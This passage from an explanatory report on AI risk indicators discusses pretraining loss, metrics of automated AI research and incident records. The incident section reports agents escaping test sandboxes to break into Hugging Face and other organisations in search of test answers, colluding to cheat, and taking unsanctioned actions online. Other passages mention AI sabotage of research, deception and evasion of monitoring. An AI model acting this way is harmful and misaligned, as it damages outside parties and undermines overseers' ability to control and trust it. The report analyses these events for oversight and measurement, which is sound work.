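Perfect scores cause a more technical problem, because the curve approaches 100% but never reaches it. Taken literally, a perfect score implies infinite ability, so the statistician has to replace it with a slightly lower one. With *a* equal to 1, replacing it with 99% places the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% places it 6.9 units above. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch's new statistical model gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Within two weeks, Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100%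 scores are clipped* that its results depend on which score replaces 100%. The strongest models get perfect scores most often, and they are the most important ones to measure in a risk table.

### Pretraining loss

A developer can measure pretraining loss before a model has gone through the later stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, across an enormous body of text. The loss is a score for how badly it predicts text that it has not seen:

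loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Each p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and N is the number of tokens. A lower loss is better. The loss is also called "log-perplexity", and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how pretraining loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". In an invented example, a model given "I" assigns a probability of 50% to "really", then 80% to "like" and 25% to "chocolate". The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39, and their average, 0.77, is the loss. If a better model gave "chocolate" 50%, the loss would fall to 0.54. The calculation doesn't test whether the model can do anything useful, but Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks performance in practice.

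On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

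If these are natural logarithms per token, as Raschka describes them, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model that produced new mathematics. Nobody could have guessed the second model's abilities from those percentages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A danger level for this row therefore can't come from theory. A developer could note the loss at which past models gained a dangerous ability, but a level for an ability that no model yet has would be a guess, as is OpenAI's range of 0.70 to 0.68.

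### The dispute over loss as a shared limit

OpenAI published its figures to support a proposal by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict data. He therefore wants developers to compare their models by loss and to base shared safety standards on it. Each developer would adopt common limits, drawn from loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

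Pretraining loss takes little computation to measure, and a developer knows it before reinforcement learning starts, which may be months before release. A limit on loss would also account for efficiency gains, which a limit on computing power misses. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using the same computing power more efficiently.

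Anthropic's reply came on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected to loss as the basis for a limit because it leaves out everything that a model gains from reinforcement learning. The Japanese news site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), set out the figures in support, which pair the loss of several OpenAI models with their score on Anthropic's internal capability index:

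| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the capability index, with almost no difference in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly equal loss. Ranking models by loss can also put them in the wrong order. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher.

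Outsiders can't reproduce the scores. The reference page *Epoch AI* explains that Anthropic adapted Epoch's method but relies mostly on private benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ECI. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is still too large to explain by the choice of benchmarks, since Epoch's public data also show reasoning models pulling ahead of their predecessors. The figures are strong evidence against using loss alone, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's actual proposal, which included other measurements.

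Kaplan also objects that developers can manipulate loss through the way they train a model or format the test. A limit based on loss would reward developers for raising a model's loss so that it looks less capable than it is. Ivanov's extreme example, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, is a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, no matter how capable it is. More realistically, a developer might leave text resembling the test sample out of pretraining and teach the missing skills later.

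The objection most relevant to safety is that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. This stage rewards results, so a model may learn to get the reward in ways its developer didn't intend. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the dispute, cites Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. Lorica adds that developers held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train models, which would make the jump larger once the limit moved.

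Kaplan would rather track a combination of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial. These measures cover more of the danger than pretraining loss does, but much of this can be measured only after a model has finished training or staff have started using it, so it gives less warning.

### How much capability rises at a fixed loss

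Ivanov tried to measure how much a limit on loss would leave uncontrolled. For 19 open-weight (publicly downloadable) reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he calculated the underlying pretrained model's loss on text newer than its training data. He then fitted a formula that predicts a reasoning model's ECI score from that loss and the model's release date.

Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so progress at fixed loss was about 52% as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same ratio held for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

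Ivanov is unsure whether it would hold. His models are open-weight, while the proposal concerns companies whose best models are closed. He also left out DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model, because it didn't fit on his machine. More importantly, the 19 models came from developers who were free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, they would put that money and talent into later training, and capability at a fixed loss might then rise faster than it did in his data. As a forecast of what would happen under a cap, the 52% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, though diminishing returns to reinforcement learning could slow the rise.

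OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of their loss curves but not the levels. The models also divide text into tokens differently, and a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. Ivanov corrected for this and ran every model on the same nine datasets. His result changed little whether he used code, web pages or other text. Companies could do the same with a shared set of texts, provided someone kept the texts out of everyone's training data.

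### When the trend changes speed

OpenAI's curve also shows how quickly a threshold can become uninformative. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra and Denain for METR (2026), fits two straight lines to OpenAI's 13 published models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Suppose a developer had set its danger level at a loss of 0.70 and wanted a year's lead time. On the old trend, it would have set its alert threshold at 0.722. On the new trend, a model series that crossed 0.722 would reach 0.70 in about seven weeks, which is less time than many safety tests take. To restore the full year, the developer would have to raise the threshold to 0.856. OpenAI's models already have losses below 0.8, so the alert would be overdue.

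The old trend in pretraining loss was also a poor guide to capability while it lasted. Most of the early fall in loss came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Mowshowitz notes that pretraining then barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet capability rose quickly in that period, which included the releases of o1 and o3. A table with loss as its only measure of general capability would have shown almost no change during some of the fastest progress in the field, then a sudden drop in 2026.

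The steep fall in 2026 may be partly an artefact. The later line is based on only some of the 13 models, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Newer models may also do better on a code sample because they train on more code. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break, and Ivanov's similar results on code and other text are also evidence against it, though they concern different models. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the early part of the curve but not the 2026 fall.

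Even if the sevenfold acceleration in loss were real, it would not mean that capability is growing seven times as fast. The record ECI scores of November 2025 and November 2026 suggest a modest acceleration at most. For an indicator table, it is sensible to calculate lead time from both the recent and long-run trends, and to plan for the shorter estimate until results from more models make clear which is right.

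Loss works best in a table as an early alarm, with an index or a time horizon to measure what later training has added:

| | Time horizon | Capability index | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it captures | Ability to finish long tasks, mostly in software | General performance across many benchmarks | Skill at predicting text after pretraining |
| What it leaves out | Work that is hard to check automatically, and most dangerous skills outside software | Abilities that no benchmark covers, and differences near perfect scores | Everything gained from reinforcement learning, tools and longer reasoning |
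| When it is available | After training | After training, once enough benchmark results exist | Before reinforcement learning |
| Cost | High, because skilled people must do long tasks | Low if the results exist, high if the index needs new benchmarks | Very low, but only for someone with access to the pretrained model |
| How a developer could game it | Train on similar tasks or exploit flaws in the scoring | Train on the benchmarks or publish only flattering results | Change the training text, the tokens or the test format |
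| Comparison across companies | Good, if one tester runs every model in the same way | Good on Epoch's public index, poor on private versions | Slopes only, unless companies share a test text and correct for tokens |

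## Measures of how far AI research is automated

AI developers increasingly use their own models to build the next ones. If this speeds up progress, every other indicator may change faster than its owner updates it, and alert thresholds will give less lead time than planned, as with the sudden fall in pretraining loss. A table therefore needs rows for how much of the research AI does and how much it speeds up that research.

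Automation can also erode the human checks on research. Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. If agents produce more code and experiments than people did, reviewers have more to check, and a company that needs fewer researchers may also have fewer reviewers. The gap could also narrow, because agents leave detailed logs and AI can help check the work. A company with plenty of reviewers may still skip reviews to save time or money, so its capacity for oversight can differ from the oversight it carries out.

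### The fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics in four groups:

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | Tests of research skill; comparisons of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams; tests of whether monitoring catches planted sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour, such as cheating or deception; yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given performance |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
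| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects by level of human review; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how computing power is divided among activities; computing's share of research spending; what AI may do without human approval |

Tests of research skill are among the easiest measures to collect because developers already publish many of the scores. They show what AI could take over, but models quickly saturate them. CORE-Bench, for example, gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models scored about 20% in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. By August 2026, Anthropic's own best task-based tests had saturated too (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). In November,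 METR reached a similar view of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Most of the tests cover software engineering, and few cover the choice of what to study. Anthropic tried to measure that choice with 129 moments from real work in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 was judged better 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when people chose badly, 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than a researcher, and the rise is more informative than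 the level.

Staff surveys also take little effort to run, and they can compare teams. If the people who train models report a much larger boost from AI than the people who work on safety, safety research may be falling behind. But the answers are subjective. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) was more critical of an earlier survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, objecting to the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but based this on other evidence.

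Defects by level of human review come closest to measuring the oversight gap. A company takes a random sample of AI-written code, analyses and logs, and records how closely people reviewed each item, what defects it had, and when someone noticed them. Suppose 2% of closely reviewed changes and 6% of skimmed changes prove defective. A company that closely reviews 800 of 1,000 changes and skims the rest would have 28 defects. If it closely reviewed only 300, it would have 48, and the breakdown would show that the increase came from thinner review rather than worse work by the AI.

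This metric takes the most work for a company to set up. Reasonable people disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis, and many outputs combine human and AI work. Teams also tend to review the riskiest changes most closely, which can make close review look less effective than it is.

Bodkin and colleagues have already used a cruder measure of attention in open-source AI projects, the number of comments reviewers leave. By the second quarter of 2026, regular contributors were submitting a median of 183% more code than in early 2024. People still reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, but the number of comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of its earlier level for those changes, and to 36% for changes with detectable AI use. The fall suggests that reviewers are paying less attention but doesn't prove it, because they may have less to say about cleaner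 code.

Attempts by AI to subvert research include sabotaging experiments, inserting back doors into code and manipulating test results. A rising count means that the research needs more oversight, even if the company stops every attempt. Monitoring can take a lot of engineering and computing power to build, and the count leaves out any attempts it misses. It is therefore best to compare the count with the results of tests in which researchers tell a model to attempt sabotage. If monitoring catches half of these planted attempts, five detected incidents might mean that ten took place. Even that could be too low, because a model that chooses to sabotage research may hide it better than one told to do so. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents during a three-week exercise, according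 to a summary linked from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Computing's share of research spending should rise if machines replace researchers. Companies can easily calculate it from their accounts, though they may share it only with a government that keeps it confidential. However, the share can also change for other reasons. A company that spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else has a share of 80%. If it doubles its computing budget to train a larger model, the share rises to 89% without any automation. Chan and colleagues' metric for how computing power is divided helps to distinguish automation from this kind of growth, because automation would shift computing power towards running models inside the company.

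### Why the companies' readings don't fit in one column

Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, as of August. Claude leads when it does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Claude at least collaborated in over 90% of the work.

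In its November 2026 post *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours. The figure for March was 23%.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to an October article by the news site Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In a November interview covered by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The statements may be compatible, because if new ideas are getting harder to find, AI could contribute a great deal and still only keep progress on its old trend. Or the company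 may have changed its view.

| Company | Reading | What the reading measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 80% in May | Share of merged code |
| Anthropic | 26% in August | Share of research and development work that Claude leads |
| OpenAI | 46% in October | Success rate on tasks of a certain length that staff gave to agents |
| Google DeepMind | No significant speed-up, reported in October | Change in the company's rate of progress |

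All four readings could be true of a single company. Its agents might write most of the code, lead a quarter of the work, fail at half of the longer tasks and leave the overall pace unchanged. A ranking of the companies by these numbers would therefore mostly reflect differences in their definitions.

Success rates from different companies may not be directly comparable. By May 2026, Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks was 76%, compared with an average of 46% for OpenAI. However, Anthropic grouped its tasks by how open-ended they were and had Claude judge the results, whereas OpenAI grouped its tasks by length. OpenAI's average also combines rates ranging from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Success rates also depend on which tasks people delegate. If researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve,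 the rate may stay flat while automation grows.

Code output is also a poor guide to speed because it can grow faster than research output. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, and his readers discussed the figure using a simple case in which coding takes up half of a researcher's time and every result needs a fixed amount of code. In that case, even instant coding could only double the output of both results and code, so an eightfold increase must mean that AI has also sped up the rest of the work or that people now write code they would once have done without.

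### From faster staff to faster progress

Staff can work several times as fast without models improving several times as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster staff would have to work to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its study of Anthropic.

The first step is that models improve through both more computing power and better methods. If each supplied half of the earlier growth and only methods sped up, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods had supplied two thirds, two and a half times would be enough. The second step is that researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

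speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in labour)

The labour speed-up is then the square of the speed-up in methods. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the speed-up in methods at two to three times, which implies a labour speed-up of four to nine times. Cotra settles on about ten times because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times.

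The agreement is only partly reassuring, because self-reports are unreliable and the result depends heavily on the square root. If labour had a weight of 0.7 and computing power 0.3, tripling the speed of methods would take a labour speed-up of about five times instead of nine. The derivation is most useful as a reminder to label rows clearly, since a table could correctly show 10 for staff productivity and 2 for the pace of progress.

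### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside measurement of the pace so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For eleven weeks from August to October, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

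METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses of the scores gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

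Including other developers' models brought the estimate down to 1.4. Bot Mutiny summarises METR's two explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Many of the tests behind the index are also close to saturation.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that the pace did not change lastingly. That argument is hard to maintain given the scores of internal models. An outside researcher who filled in this row using only public releases might therefore have missed the acceleration.

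METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, that estimate implies that Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

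Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that this evidence could speed up other developers. The redactions cover estimates of progress in methods, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, among other things. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence they covered. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, which is one of the few direct ways to see whether safety work is keeping up.

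The table entry should therefore be "about 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3, on well-specified tasks", with a note that outsiders can't check most of the evidence. The qualification about tasks is easily lost. For example, AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which sounds as if it covers everything the systems do.

### What Anthropic had said in August

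Three months earlier, Anthropic had acknowledged in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR saw a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in that version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

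The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold at 2. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. Measurements of this kind are too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November 2026, as Cotra reports, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing of 10 November it declared the threshold met.

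### How much automation is too much?

Bodkin and colleagues criticize Chan and colleagues for setting no danger levels. The same criticism applies to Anthropic and OpenAI, since neither has proposed a level of its published automation metrics that would trigger limits. The threshold at 2 partly answers this criticism because it is a specific number, but it applies to the pace of progress, which is little evidence of whether anyone still understands the research. Nobody has said whether it is safe for Claude to lead 26% of the work, or whether 50% would be safe.

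A numerical threshold may be hard to justify. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. One respondent warned that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it relates to the danger people are worried about.

Their alternative is a comprehension audit, which resembles a thesis defence. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and give the people responsible for it short notice to attend a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. There, those people explain the work without using AI. Between them, they must thoroughly understand the design, the software's behaviour and the reasons for the main decisions, and be familiar with the results. They don't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field knows.

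The auditors grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including internal releases, until the team has fixed the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and may have to withdraw earlier releases.

The auditors can examine only a sample. If a fraction f of all the work would fail and the auditors pick n pieces at random, then:

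chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 42% chance of finding none, and it takes 90 audits to reach a 99% chance of finding one. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding but likely to miss the one badly understood change that causes an accident. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to choose some cases because they show signs of risk, such as a large change that people barely reviewed.

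In an indicator table, the failure rate would be a control indicator with an action already attached, unlike any of the company readings. Someone would still have to judge how much understanding is enough, and Bodkin and colleagues admit that their grading rules are immature and that they have no real-world experience of such audits. The table would also need a separate row for the pace of progress, because a team could pass every audit while models improved three times as fast as before. The auditors' independence is another weak point, because most organisations able to do this work currently depend on developers for access.

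## Incident counts and near misses

Capability scores and automation metrics are mostly about what AI could do. Incident rows are lagging indicators, though a small incident can also warn of a larger one.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tracks AI events in the news. It classes an event as an incident if an AI system has caused harm, and as a hazard if the system plausibly could cause harm but has not. A near miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but did not.

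These categories overlap. If a power company gives an untested agent control of its cooling pumps, that is a hazard from the first day. If the agent switches the pumps off and an operator restarts them in time to prevent a serious accident, the event is a near miss. If a pump breaks in the process, the event is also an incident, though a much smaller one.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) notes that laws and databases differ on whether near misses count as incidents and whether someone must have been harmed. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive, includes alleged harms. A row labelled "incidents" therefore needs a written definition, because otherwise its owner can lower the count by narrowing the meaning.

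### The test-environment escapes of 2026

AI developers measure a model's hacking ability by asking it to break into a simulated network. In 2026, models from several developers attacked real computers during such tests.

In the best-documented case, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off the usual misuse filters to measure the models' full ability.

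The break-in took place over the weekend of 11 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) adds that staff took weeks to notice that models had begun working together in the spring to cheat on tests. A press report collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* says that two employees warned top executives months before the break-in and that the executives ignored them.

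OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude broke into real organisations' systems in six of these runs, affecting three organisations in total. Because Anthropic and an outside testing partner had misunderstood each other, the test machines had internet access, although Claude had been told in its instructions that they didn't. In the most serious case, Claude got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data.

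The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found all three on 23 and 24 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. A record built from victims' complaints or press reports would have missed them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident days later. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents taking "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine test. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped, but they went beyond the task. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, dates the activity to 25–28 July and states that the attempts failed and did no known harm.

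Meta then became the third major developer to admit to such an incident, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*. By December, Google had also done so, according to *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026).

OpenAI did not volunteer every case. In September, outside researchers reported that its agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then admitted not disclosing the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the company had treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident and the wiki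 posts as an example of misalignment, like others it had already shared. The distinction has some basis because only the Hugging Face case breached another company's security. But it also meant that the staff who classified the event effectively decided whether the public would hear of it.

The early reports also understated what had happened. A week after its first statement, OpenAI added that its models had used accounts on four other services during the attack. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* covers later reports in which OpenAI and Anthropic added to what they had first disclosed.

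An incident row should therefore record both the date the event happened and the date someone found it, and its owner should revise old readings. If Anthropic had filled in a row for such break-ins on 30 June, it would have entered zero for the second quarter, when the correct figure was at least one.

### How the records graded the same events

Human editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID) group reports of the same event under one number, so the Hugging Face case is a single incident with 12 reports. They also group "variants", which are similar events with the same causes, harms and AI system, under the first known case. The AISI case has its own entry, number 1633. If the numbering has few gaps, the database held around 1,600 incidents by the summer of 2026.

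The OECD monitor uses software to collect and classify news stories, and it produced at least ten entries about the Hugging Face case. New entries appeared when OpenAI paused development and when Alabama opened an investigation. Another entry, *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), combines separate events at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot. Unless someone merges the duplicates and splits the combined entries, the number of entries partly measures press attention.

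The monitor also grades the same event inconsistently. In *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), it classed the event as an incident on the grounds that the attack disrupted critical infrastructure. Ten days later, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) classed it as a hazard because "no direct harm has occurred", although the entry's summary describes breaches at several companies. The software seems to grade the emphasis of each article, so a story about an investigation or a new product can lead it to class a past break-in as a hazard rather than an incident.

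MIT's AI Risk Initiative sorts incidents into 7 domains and 24 subdomains, such as false or misleading information. Michaels, Saeri and Slattery caution in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (2026) that each incident is listed under only one domain, even if it spans several. An agent that escapes and copies personal data could belong under either privacy or AI system safety, so a reader who checks only one of those domains may miss it.

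Legal reporting duties should in principle give better data, because developers know things that journalists don't. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to Brookings, they have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that reports must give the date and nature of the incident and are exempt from public records requests. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the state will publish only a yearly summary without names, so outsiders can update a table row based on these reports only once a year.

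*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The likely reason, which Gomez and colleagues had identified before the break-in, is that most of the law's triggers require confirmed harm. Even the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The only trigger that does not require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risks, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

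OpenAI afterwards asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) also advises the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. This advice matters beyond California because New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

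The European Union has a similar gap. Its AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", and its code of practice implements this requirement for developers of general-purpose models. The code covers weapons of mass destruction, hacking, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. But Gomez and colleagues point out that the Act's definition requires harm to have already occurred, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. When they wrote in spring 2026, no binding AI rules anywhere required developers to report near misses.

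| Case | Time from event to disclosure | Known effect | Treatment in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 5 days until Hugging Face disclosed it, 10 until OpenAI took responsibility | Break-in at Hugging Face and use of accounts on four other services | AIID: one incident. OECD: at least ten entries, with conflicting grades. California: below the reporting threshold |
| Anthropic's tests | Three to four months for the earliest | Break-ins at three organisations | OECD: incident |
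| AISI's tests | About a week | None known | AIID: one incident |

### What a rising count means

Four things multiply together to give the number of incidents on record:

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share that someone notices × share that someone reports

Suppose that in one year the use of agents triples, better monitoring doubles the share of incidents that developers notice, and better safeguards halve the number of incidents per use. The count of noticed incidents triples, even though each use is half as risky.

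All of these factors were changing in 2026. Anthropic's count went from zero to three in two days because the company started looking for incidents. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, according to an Axios report quoted in Parekh's *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (2026). A less reliable source, oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*, counts 698 incidents, with a fivefold rise in six months. Its count comes from transcripts that people made public, so it depends on how many users post their conversations and how interesting they find misbehaviour.

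A developer can keep its search effort constant by checking a random sample of the same size in the same way every quarter. A rise in the number of cases found in that sample is much better evidence of a real change than a rise in the number that happen to be discovered.

### Choosing a denominator

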